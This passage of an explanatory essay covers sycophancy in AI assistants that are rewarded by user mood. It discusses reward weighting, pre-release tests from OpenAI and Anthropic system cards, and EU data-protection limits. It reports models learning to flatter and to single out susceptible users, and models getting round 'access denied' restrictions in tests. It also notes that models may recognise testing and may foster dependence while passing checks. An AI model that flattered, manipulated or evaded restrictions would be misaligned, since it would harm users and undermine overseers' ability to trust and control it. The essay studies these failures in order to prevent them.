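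Even a properly scaled signal can decide the outcome when the other rewards don't differ between replies. If our user writes that she feels low tonight, several replies may be equally accurate and safe. Suppose the weighted mood signal is 0.3 higher for the more flattering of two such replies. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, the ideal policy makes that reply e^(0.3/0.1), or about 20, times as likely as the other, if both were equally likely at first. A low weight therefore protects least in personal conversations, where correctness checks have little to measure.

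Another option is to cap the credit the assistant gets from each user, for instance by counting at most a 3-point rise in their weekly mood rating. This reduces the reward for singling out the few people who respond strongly to flattery, as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to do. But it also means the assistant gets no more credit for helping someone out of a very bad month than for raising their rating by 3 points.

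### Tests before release

The GPT-4o update reached users partly because no launch test measured sycophancy. Anderson and colleagues propose tests that distinguish comforting users from telling them they are right, and others that check long conversations for signs of growing dependence, entrenched beliefs or regret. Developers would rerun the same scenarios after every major update and compare which groups of users the model affirms and which it challenges. Comparing groups could reveal a model that treats only a few users badly.

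Developers now run some tests of this kind. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, lists sycophancy among the behaviours assessed before release. Anthropic also describes its work to reduce sycophancy in a post on users' well-being. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance in which software plays a difficult user over a long conversation. The score is the share of the assistant's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, and GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. OpenAI built these tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, so the failure rates do not show how often problems occur in ordinary use.

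The card also describes several alignment tests that OpenAI constructed after Astra had finished training, which makes them something like a held-out measure. One recorded whether the model tried to get round a restriction it met while working, such as an "access denied" error. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This is better evidence than a test the model might have trained on, though it concerns obedience to restrictions rather than flattery. OpenAI warns that a model may recognise that it is being tested, and that a test with no failures doesn't establish reliable behaviour elsewhere.

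User feedback can also supply test cases without being used as a reward. For Astra, OpenAI took conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models and checked whether the new model repeated the flagged error or made others. Because the check is for factual errors, flattering the user doesn't help a false answer pass.

Anthropic's 2026 summaries mostly compare each model with its predecessors. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 similar to previous models on prompts about user well-being, and Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports some worse responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with these by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai, and planned to address them in training for later models. Such instructions can work quickly, but they don't protect people who use the model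 through another company's product unless that company adds its own.

These comparisons measure "user well-being" by how a model responds to prompts. They don't track how its users are doing a month later, so an assistant could pass and still slowly make people more dependent on it. Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a gradual decline, just as four small changes in trust can go unnoticed.

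### Legal limits on the data

Nearly every check requires more personal data, and in the European Union the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of some of it. Article 9 forbids processing health data, or data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception is the person's explicit consent for a specified purpose. A user's views on immigration would reveal a political opinion, though her rating of "most people can be trusted" may not by itself. Health data include data about mental health, so the rule covers answers to a depression questionnaire and might cover months of low mood ratings.

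Article 7 lets users withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. The developer can delete a user's answers from a database, but those answers have already influenced the model's parameters, and the regulation doesn't specify what should happen to a trained model. Article 5 limits collection to what a stated purpose requires. A developer therefore needs a specific reason for each held-out question and follow-up, and can't collect answers just because they might be useful. Consent also affects the statistics, because people who refuse to report their politics or mood may differ from those who agree.

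The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to sort individuals by political opinion. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, which covers estimating a user's mood from her voice but not asking her to type it.

Article 5 of the AI Act also bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It is less clear how the ban applies to an assistant that learned to manipulate users without anybody intending it, because "purposefully" suggests intent. An assistant that raised its users' trust by a few points would probably not break this rule, because the harm must be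 significant.
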